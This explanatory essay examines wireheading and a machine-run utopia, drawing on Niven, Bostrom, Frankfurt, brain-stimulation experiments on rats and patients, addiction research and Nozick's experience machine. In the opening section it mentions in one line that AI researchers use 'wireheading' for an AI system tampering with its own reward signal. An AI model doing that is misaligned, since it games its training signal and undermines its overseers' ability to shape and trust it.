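# Wireheading and the freedom to refuse pleasure in a machine-run utopia

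## What are wireheading and a machine-run utopia?

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, by electrode, drug or other means, instead of through the events that normally cause it, such as good news, dinner or a love affair. Suppose a person asks a benevolent machine, one able to do almost anything, for a year of unbroken bliss. The machine could provide it by wireheading and keep the person fed, clean and healthy for the whole year, without anyone else having to lose anything. It is still unclear whether the person would be better off, and whether the machine should agree.

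The term comes from the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven. In January 1969 the magazine *Galaxy* published his novella "The Organleggers", later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts how the detective Gil Hamilton finds an old friend, Owen Jennison, dead in an armchair with a grin on his face. Jennison has starved to death over several weeks while a current stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. In the opening pages of Niven's *Death by Ecstasy*, a cord runs from a wall socket to a small black cylinder in the top of the dead man's head. Niven calls the cylinder a "droud" and its user a "current addict". People in the story have little sympathy for current addicts, because everyone who gets a droud knows that addiction will follow. Hamilton suspects that Jennison never agreed to it.

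The word "wirehead" may have appeared slightly later than the novella. A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* skimmed the 1969 text, found only "current addiction", and traced "wirehead" to another Gil Hamilton story, "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. Other contributors remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), though none gave a page. Niven took the idea from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean an AI system's tampering with its own reward signal.

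A machine-run utopia is an imagined society in which a benevolent and vastly capable AI meets every material need and grants personal requests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about a world of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom calls most older utopias "shallow" because they still have scarcity and sickness, and only share out goods and medical care more fairly. A deep utopia has solved those problems, and in one possible version a superintelligence runs everything. Its inhabitants also know how to wirehead safely. They can walk through the woods at sunrise feeling a blend of the greatest joys anyone has ever felt, then go somewhere else in the afternoon and feel a different blend. Bostrom suspects that wireheading disgusts people because they know only poor approximations of it, such as drugs and pornography. That is a fair warning against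 judging wireheading by Jennison's death in Niven's story, since he died because nobody was feeding him, and the machine would feed people.

Everyone in such a society has three choices. They can have the machine switch off their pain, stay in bliss indefinitely, or refuse both and keep the ordinary mixture of pleasure and pain. Refusing requires nothing of the machine, but it is harder than it looks because the offer stays open every day afterwards.

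### What would make the year of bliss good for someone

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike things such as wealth, which are valuable only as a means to something else. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a scheme that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

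Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is, so a year of machine-made bliss is about as good as a year can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry tests this view with a soul waiting in heaven to be born. The soul can choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life, or the life of an oyster, barely sentient and mildly pleased, for as long as it likes. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life must become the better choice at some length, but many people say they would never take it. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. Critics reply that something besides pleasantness must then make some pleasures better, which would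 mean that Mill had stopped being a hedonist. It is unclear where wireheading falls on Mill's scale, because Einstein's excitement at relativity, supplied to someone who has discovered nothing, might be a higher pleasure or just a very good copy of one. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

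According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. If only present desires count, the year of bliss is good for anyone who asks for it, because they want it. But a teenager whose mother has forbidden a nightclub may want, for a moment, to shoot himself to get back at her, and nobody thinks it would be good for him to succeed. So desire theorists look at a whole life. Parfit objects to merely adding up the satisfied desires in that life. He imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure, causes a strong craving every morning, and brings severe suffering if the user skips it. Taking it would satisfy a desire every day for life, yet there seems to be no reason to start. One revision gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as not wanting to be an addict. Another counts only the desires a person would have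 if fully informed, since someone raised in a monastery from early childhood may choose to stay only because they can't picture anything else. Even then, a brilliant and well-informed mathematician might want above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be the best life for her. Wireheading makes these revisions urgent, because a machine that can create desires as easily as it satisfies them could make nearly any life a success if satisfied desires were merely added up.

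Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. Pleasure can be on the list too, so the year of bliss would have some value, but it would lack most of the other goods. The common complaint is that such lists are elitist because they count things as good for people whether or not those people like them. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid view on which friendship, say, benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of well-being has direct moral implications on its own. Someone could therefore be certain that a year of bliss would be wasted and still think that the machine has no right to refuse it.

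### Desires about desires

People who think that usually care about something other than well-being, mostly agency or autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose among real options and affect what happens by acting. (Empowerment, a related measure from AI research, expresses in bits how many distinguishable future states an agent can bring about by its actions.) Autonomy is governing one's life by desires and values that are one's own. Agency and autonomy often occur together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself doesn't guarantee having more options later. A prisoner with firm convictions, for example, may have plenty of autonomy but very little agency. It is also possible to have plenty of agency but little autonomy, as when someone has many options but an advertiser planted their desires.

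Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) contains the most influential answer to the question of what makes a desire one's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the drug. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. He attaches most importance to second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be one's will. His example of a second-order desire that isn't a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

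Frankfurt then describes two addicts with the same physical condition. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, but he always ends up taking the drug. Frankfurt thinks this addict can truthfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, because he has taken sides against it. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it. He may be clever about getting the drug and have mixed feelings about taking it, but he has no view on which feeling should prevail. Frankfurt thinks this lack of concern means that the wanton is not fully a person, however well he reasons.

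A third character, the willing addict, is delighted with his condition. According to Pomona College course notes on the paper, Frankfurt thinks the addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to want it, but that his will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it.

A person who asked for endless bliss could end up like any of these three, and all three might look equally happy from outside. The unwilling one would be trapped in it against their will, while the willing one is much harder to judge. The wanton may be the most worrying if the person was not a wanton beforehand, because the bliss would then have removed their ability to take a view on it.

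Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain. The account has a well-known weakness, which is that manipulation or oppression can shape people's second-order desires just as it shapes their cravings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) therefore raises the threat of a regress, in which a third level of desire is needed to validate the second, and a fourth to validate the third. One response is to add a historical condition, that the person must have acquired their second-order desires in the right sort of way. This condition can seem like a technicality when the manipulators are human, but a machine that can adjust a brain could install both a craving and the approval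 of it within hours.

### The central conflict

Two rules look natural for a machine-run utopia. Both are attractive, and they collide as soon as one modest prediction about people comes true.

1. The granting rule: the machine grants every request that affects only the person making it.
2. The open-choice rule: everyone always keeps the ability to choose otherwise.
3. The prediction: some people will request states that remove that ability.

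Suppose a woman asks for permanent bliss so absorbing that she will never again be able to think of leaving it. She has no dependants and her request affects only her, so the granting rule requires the machine to comply. But complying would leave her unable to choose otherwise, which breaks the open-choice rule, and refusing in order to protect her future choices would break the granting rule. A more intelligent or benevolent machine would face the same problem, because the two rules logically conflict in this case. A single such request is enough to produce the conflict, and in a population of billions with unlimited free time, someone would very likely make one.

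One objection is that a good enough machine could perhaps offer only the kind of bliss that leaves people able to stop, like that of Bostrom's walker in the woods. But the woman asked for something else, so the machine would still be refusing her. Another is that her request perhaps affects other people, because friends would miss her. That is true of many people but not all. A better objection is that she could still leave at any time and would just never want to. Whether this is a real difference depends on why she stays. Wanting a reward, in the sense of being driven towards it, and liking it, in the sense of enjoying it, are partly separate brain processes. Someone who stays because she enjoys every minute is therefore in a different position from someone who can't stop reaching for the switch.

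The request for a single year is milder because the person may be unable to choose anything during the year but regains the ability afterwards. Whether the open-choice rule allows this depends on how strictly "always" is read. A strict reading forbids it, but would also forbid a general anaesthetic. A looser reading allows lapses that end by themselves. But when the year is up, the machine will presumably ask whether the person would like another, and it isn't obvious how much weight to give the answer.

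Most proposals give up part of the granting rule. They add safety settings, such as a cap on bliss or a floor on suffering, which limit what the machine will do to or for a person. A choice-preserving safeguard is a rule meant to keep everyone able to choose differently later. Either can involve paternalism, which means overriding a person's wishes for their own good. Soft paternalism overrides choices that were not really voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides voluntary ones. Refusing the woman is hard paternalism if she was calm and well informed when she asked. People can also limit themselves by self-binding, which means arranging now for their own later wishes to be refused. Niven's hero Louis Wu seems to do this in *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* (2005) when he has his droud set up with a complicated timer.

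The same conflict can arise without bliss. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machine's help is absent, so that someone who wants to climb Everest at real risk of death can do so. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines a climber there who falls into a crevasse and, while dying, shouts that they regret the choice and want to be saved. Rescuing them would mean that the danger they asked for had never been real, but leaving them there would mean ignoring a clear plea for help. The reviewer wonders about a safe word agreed in advance, then asks whether it should be legal to enter a zone without one, which they call a tough question and leave open.

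## What happens when people can stimulate their own pleasure circuits?

The rat experiments that gave Niven his idea began by accident. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds, at McGill University in Montreal, was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into a rat's brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the enclosure where it had received the last burst. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds went home and announced he had made a real discovery. He and his colleague Peter Milner then tested rats in a box where they could supply the current themselves.

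NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes an experiment in which, during three hours of testing, each press of a large lever sent current to the electrode. For another thirty minutes, the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner measured how many half-minute intervals contained at least one press. They took a spot to be rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than off, and punishing if it pressed less. The strongest effects came from the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. Olds and Milner called the control this reward gave them over the animals "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward". At some other spots the rats did all they could to avoid the current, and at many they were indifferent to it.

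The famous pedal-pressing rates come from *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). A rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal stimulated the back of the hypothalamus through an electrode, rats often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. The highest rate was 7,000, with an electrode in the midbrain. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation. Well-fed rats tolerated more painful shocks to the feet for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal.

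How long the rats kept pressing the lever depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward behaved differently. One of them pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day and still only 1,000 times when it had it all day, so it seems to have had enough. Even at the more compelling sites, stronger stimulation is not always better. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats one lever that raised the current slightly with each press and another that lowered it. Both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds for hours.

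### Rats that stopped eating

The story that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation comes mainly from Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation* (1965). Their rats could eat only during a short daily session, when they had one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the session on stimulation and starved. *On the neural computation of utility* lists this result with other things rats will do for stimulation, such as running uphill while jumping hurdles.

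Routtenberg and Lindy suspected that the current was suppressing appetite, perhaps by changing the rats' temperature and blood sugar. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested a simpler explanation, that the rats preferred the current. They gave sixteen thirsty rats half an hour a day with a water lever on one wall and a stimulation lever on the opposite one, and later repeated the test with hungry rats and food. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, and the same eight later neglected the food. Rossi and Stutz had taped the timing of each rat's stimulation. They then switched off the stimulation lever and played the tape back, so that each rat received the same current at the same moments without pressing the lever. The rats went on working for their food and water much as usual. They had neglected their meals because they could not press both levers at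 once and preferred the stimulation, not because the current had made them less hungry.

A machine that supplied bliss on request would be closer to the tape than to the lever, because people wouldn't have to skip meals to keep the current on. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* also suggests that stimulation supplied this way need not lead to starvation. Rats in the study received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where seven of Rossi and Stutz's eight self-deprivers had their electrodes. The rats in the study lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight with the current still on. But the experimenters chose the current, at a strength suited to treating patients, so the rats might not have crossed a grid to get it.

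### Robert Heath's patients

The first people who could describe how the stimulation felt were mostly patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. The Tulane programme began in 1950, ran for three decades and involved about 100 patients (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*). Many of them came from the back wards of the state mental hospitals. Press coverage was nearly all admiring until the early 1970s. When Heath's team stimulated the septal area of one severely depressed woman, she said, "You must be hitting some goody place" (quoted in Taylor, 2012, *Wireheading*).

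The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* draws on Heath's account of him. Heath placed electrodes in several parts of B-19's brain and, for limited periods, let him operate them with a push-button device. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in three hours on one occasion, and 900 and 1,500 times on others. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested each time Heath took the device away. Because Heath controlled when he could use it, B-19 had little chance to neglect other things for it.

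Heath wronged this man badly. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he was in a poor position to refuse a doctor. He was gay and had called heterosexual sex "repugnant", and Heath used the pleasure from the electrodes to try to make him heterosexual. Heath showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, then paid a woman $50 to have sex with him while wires ran from his head to recording instruments in the next room. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, presented the results as a finding with important implications for treatment. Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*.

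The science was poor as well. Heath claimed that B-19 stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review of his work cast doubt on this. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". The button-press counts are probably the most trustworthy part of the record. B-19's 1,200 presses come to 400 an hour, a fraction of the rate reached by Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

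In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In a passage reproduced in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the brain-implant researcher José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks. The man's favourite button, which stimulated the septal region, made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. But he never reached orgasm, and he often felt impatient and anxious.

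Heath later told two journalists that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they feel good, and that only the depressed show a big response. Taylor takes this as evidence that most people would be satisfied with a moderate level. One interview remark is weak evidence for that, especially since Heath had no comparison group of healthy people. Still, a reasonable guess is that people with bearable lives have less reason to stimulate themselves.

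### A woman who controlled her own dial

In the case that looks most like Niven's current addicts, the stimulation was meant to relieve chronic pain, not to produce pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus. She could turn on the stimulator when the pain was bad and set its strength herself. She soon found that the current also gave her erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. The feeling was best when she ran the device continuously at three quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. She became sexually aroused but did not reach orgasm.

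At her worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family and stopped washing, and a chronic sore formed on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She kept going even though the current repeatedly sent her heart into an abnormally fast rhythm, and she tampered with the device to get more stimulation from it. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks, spells of feeling detached from herself and bouts of compulsive water drinking, and she became almost completely inactive. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* adds that her family finally pressed her to get help.

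When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, the left side of her body became weak and numb and her verbal abilities declined, although her spatial abilities improved. They concluded that the case established a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation (treatment through implanted electrodes). But one case can't show how common such addiction is, and Taylor notes that the woman already had a history of addiction. She doesn't seem to be unique, though. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease, reported in 2005, who grew fond of the morphine-like sensation he got from switching his stimulator off and on.

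She resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict on the days she asked for limits, but she was harder to classify when she demanded the device back.

### Patients whose doctors held the setting

In most modern treatment, the doctor sets the voltage. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a case, retold in Nautilus, in which the patient disagreed. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and the treatment was working. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, and the man rated his well-being and anxiety at each one on a scale of 1 to 10.

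At 1 volt, his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety was 8. At 2 volts, the scores were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his well-being reached 10, his anxiety vanished and he broke into a huge smile. He told Synofzik it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose back to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which put him at roughly normal levels of both.

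The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up before he went home, because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to change in response to events. The man gave in, went home at 3 volts, came to a few check-ups and then disappeared. There is no record of him neglecting anything. Synofzik and his co-authors wrote that patients don't choose the settings of a heart pacemaker either, though they thought raising someone's mood this way was not necessarily unethical. But they had no evidence that it would do the patient any good, and the system and operation together cost at least $70,000, though cost would not be an obstacle in a machine-run utopia.

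Another doctor went further and took away happiness that a patient already had. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman whom the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. One group of settings on her device did nothing for her compulsions but suddenly made her feel very happy. She asked Denys to keep those settings because she finally felt well. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

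Schermer thinks Denys was probably justified, partly because a patient's wish doesn't oblige a doctor to act on it. But she doesn't accept the argument that the woman's request was merely an effect of the current. If the woman understood where her new mood came from and approved of the change, Schermer would count the request as autonomous. Schermer therefore relies on the person's judgement after the change. Other philosophers hold that the person must approve beforehand, which is a safer rule if the same current can alter both the mood and the person's judgement of it. The woman seems to have had no chance to approve beforehand, since nobody had expected her to become happy.

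Not every electrode near the reward system produces patients like these. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, targets a different area, and says her patients feel she has removed something rather than given them something. One woman with a past alcohol problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her there was nothing to wait for. Mayberg expects that stimulating the reward system itself will create people "who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer, who does stimulate it, disagrees. He targets the medial forebrain bundle, the same tract that Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food to stimulate, and he told Nautilus that he had never seen even mild mania in those patients. The worst reaction to too much current was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both have a method to defend, but Schlaepfer was reporting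 what he had seen, while Mayberg was making a prediction.

### Being driven without enjoying it

The narcoleptic man never reached the end point, so some of these patients may not have been enjoying themselves much. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades distinguishing wanting from liking. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a review from his laboratory, applies the distinction to food. Berridge measures liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

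Berridge and Terry Robinson described one half of the evidence in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998). Earlier researchers had taken dopamine, a chemical messenger, for the brain's pleasure signal. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all of it in the reward circuits of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But they licked their lips as much as normal rats do when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, showing that they still liked sugar even though they would do nothing to get it.

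Berridge and Valenstein, Heath's critic, studied rats that ate eagerly whenever current flowed into the lateral hypothalamus. Their paper, *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?* (1991), reports how the rats' faces responded to tastes while the current was on. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike. The current had made them want food without making them like it more.

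Wanting is also more than a response to an unmet need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews experiments in which rats could deliver food straight to their stomachs. Some never learned to press for it, and others worked for only about 30% of their normal calories, although the food relieved their hunger. So people's cravings might persist even if a machine kept all their needs satisfied.

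Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, and in ordinary life people mostly want what they like. In the human cases, B-19 reported pleasure and Synofzik's patient was plainly delighted at 4 volts. The woman with the thalamic electrode also enjoyed the sensations at first, but her days of stimulation eventually left her anxious and inactive, and she still couldn't stop adjusting the dial. A machine that judged by behaviour could not tell enjoyment from compulsion, since either would make a person press the button all day and protest when anyone took it away. It would have to look at the person's brain or ask them while the current was off, and even then craving might affect their answer.

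### Many people stop

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so craving grows while enjoyment stays flat or fades. Even so, many addicted people recover.

The classic evidence concerns American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, strong and easy to find. Lee Robins, John Helzer and Darlene Davis interviewed 898 returned soldiers for *Narcotic Use in Southeast Asia and Afterward* (1975). Almost half of the general sample had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about one in five had become dependent. Most of them stopped once they were home. When Robins and her colleagues interviewed veterans again for *Vietnam Veterans Three Years after Vietnam* (1980), about half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam had used heroin since their return, but only about one in eight had become addicted again.

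The usual explanation is that the men had left behind the war, the boredom and the cheap supply. That must be much of the reason, and it is discouraging for a machine-run utopia, where nobody could move away from the offer. But it can't be the whole reason, because half of these men used heroin again in America, and most of those who did were not addicted again.

Scientists still disagree about how far addiction removes choice. Alan Leshner, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997) that drug use starts as voluntary and becomes compulsive as the brain changes. The psychologist Gene Heyman replied in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that most people who ever become addicted have quit by about thirty, usually without treatment and for ordinary reasons such as money, work and children, which would not cure a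 disease like Alzheimer's. Defenders of the disease view answer that the people who quit on their own had milder cases, and that patients in clinics relapse repeatedly.

Carl Hart, a psychologist at Columbia University, had regular users of crack cocaine live in a hospital ward and choose between a dose of the drug and a small reward, as John Tierney recounts in *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts* (2013). When the dose was large they usually took it, but when it was small they often preferred five dollars, even though they would not receive the money until they left weeks later. When Hart raised the payment to twenty dollars, they all took the money. The users could still choose, at least in a quiet ward with a known dose, and their choices depended on what else was available. Wireheading might be worse than crack in this respect. If a starving rat prefers electrode stimulation to food,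 it could be hard to persuade a person to give it up for any sum of money, and money would be worth little in a society where the machine supplies everything.

In the newest work on the reward system, researchers mostly try to reduce wanting. Ali Rezai and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, aimed ultrasound through the skull at the nucleus accumbens of eight people with severe opioid addiction. After one twenty-minute session, their craving in response to drug-related images fell by about 90% on average, and it was still low three months later. The study had no sham treatment for comparison, so expectation may explain some of the fall. If the effect holds up, technology that can trap people could also be used to free them without surgery, provided that they or someone else asked for it.

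### Taking away the side effects

A machine able to do almost anything would not use Heath's wires, and it would presumably avoid causing the racing heart, the weak left side and the ulcerated finger. Most of the visible damage in these cases therefore has little bearing on such a machine. Neither does starvation, since Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating when they didn't have to work for the stimulation. Whether the remaining bliss would be good for anyone is a philosophical question that no electrode study can settle.

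Compulsion is harder to rule out. If the technology stimulated the wanting system, users might be unable to stop, even if it kept them healthy. The obvious remedy is to stimulate only liking. Berridge's dopamine-depleted rats suggest that liking can survive with hardly any wanting, but they are a discouraging precedent because they would not even cross the cage for food. If the machine left wanting intact, people would presumably learn to want the pleasure, as they do with most things they like. Nobody has yet shown that a person can feel intense artificial pleasure for months without coming to want more.

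Nobody has tried it on contented people either. Every patient in these studies was ill, and preferring stimulation to chronic pain or severe anxiety is different from preferring it to a good life. The comparison between patients who controlled their own stimulation and patients whose doctors controlled it is also weaker than it looks. The woman who controlled her own device lost two years to it, while Synofzik's patient went home at a normal setting, but the two had different illnesses and electrodes in different places.

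The two cases show that a machine would face two different kinds of request. The woman asked for limits and then demanded their removal, so granting either wish would mean refusing the other. The German patient is in some ways a harder case. He had been stimulated at 4 volts the day before, which may have influenced him, but when he asked for more he was at 3 volts, with ordinary levels of well-being and anxiety. His request wasn't frantic, and he only wanted to be a little happier.

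## Is a life of chosen bliss bad for the person who lives it?

A hedonist would say that if turning up the German patient's stimulator makes him happier, it does him good, and would find it odd to ask for further evidence. For decades, ethics textbooks treated Robert Nozick's experience machine as proof that hedonism is wrong.

In *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can make a person feel that she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, she thinks it is all really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

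Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. Nozick therefore called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine limits its users to a human-made world, and many people want to stay open to something deeper.

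Nozick then tried to improve the offer with two more machines. A "transformation machine" could make the user brave and kind before she plugged in, and a "result machine" could bring about whatever she would have achieved in the world. He thought these would not be enough, because the machines would still be living people's lives for them. A machine that grants every wish is close to his result machine.

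In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick changed the offer from two years at a time to the rest of one's life, and asked whether this would be the best life a person could have. He allowed that the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses", so he had no objection to an afternoon in the tank, and perhaps none to a year. But the year of bliss is renewable, so it is more like his 1974 version, where a lifetime in the tank consists of two-year stays.

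### Where the critics attack

The argument against hedonism is easier to assess in steps:

1. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure than a life outside it.
2. If hedonism is true, the life with more pleasure is better for the person who lives it.
3. Most people judge that a life in the machine would not be better for them.
4. The best explanation of this judgement is that something besides pleasure, such as contact with reality, is good for people in itself.
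5. So hedonism is probably false.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, we can't directly infer what is valuable from what most people value. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Few critics dispute the second premise, which is close to a definition of hedonism. Ben Bramble disputed the first in 2016, arguing that AI was too primitive to provide the pleasures of love and friendship, and that wiping the user's memory might replace her with somebody else, who would get the pleasure instead. Both points contradict the thought experiment, which assumes that the machine works perfectly and the user survives. The point about AI is also less convincing now. Mousa (2024), in *'Experience machines'*, quotes one chatbot user who had fallen in love with an AI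 and another who was comforting theirs because it had been crying all morning.

Matthew Silverstein attacks the fourth premise. He holds that the desire for pleasure lies behind all other desires, so people who refuse the machine are avoiding something they find unpleasant to think about. But people who turn down a lifetime of pleasure look like counterexamples to his theory, and he can save it only by assuming they have desires they aren't aware of. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a simpler explanation, that people confuse what is good for them with what is morally good. A life in a tank helps nobody, so they rate it lower. The most popular explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Critics who appeal to it also doubt the third premise, since they think most people would stop refusing if asked more fairly.

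### What people say when asked

Nozick never tested his prediction. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

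De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reports whether 72 students would leave a machine for real life, with 24 students answering each of three versions of the question. When real life was a maximum-security prison, three students (13%) wanted to leave the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did, and when De Brigard said nothing about real life, 54% did. In a further version, he stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% preferred to stay. He concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they have, whether or not it is real.

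The 13% figure gets more attention than it deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as the share who chose reality, without mentioning that reality meant prison. The figure shows little except that people prefer a pleasant illusion to jail. The Monaco result is more interesting, because half the students turned down a fortune to stay in a simulation. Status quo bias could explain their choice, but so could the fact that leaving the machine meant losing everyone they had ever known.

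Dan Weijers ran larger and more careful studies, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He first gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the scenario's rules, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Weijers then wrote a new scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society, and 54.5% of 77 students picked the machine.

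Weijers had earlier argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse. His later figures, in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), make it look less important. Of the 40-point difference between the two scenarios, 12 points come from removing the status quo, 12 from asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 from removing other distractions in Nozick's wording.

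The same slides report newer surveys of American adults. Of 140 people offered a permanent place in a machine with much better experiences and no health problems, 42% thought accepting would be best for them. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, and 68% of them thought accepting would be best. So much of the apparent attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. Respondents who had felt depressed that week were also more likely to accept, which fits Heath's remark that only the depressed respond strongly to stimulation. But Weijers had tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and he called this part of the work "fishing".

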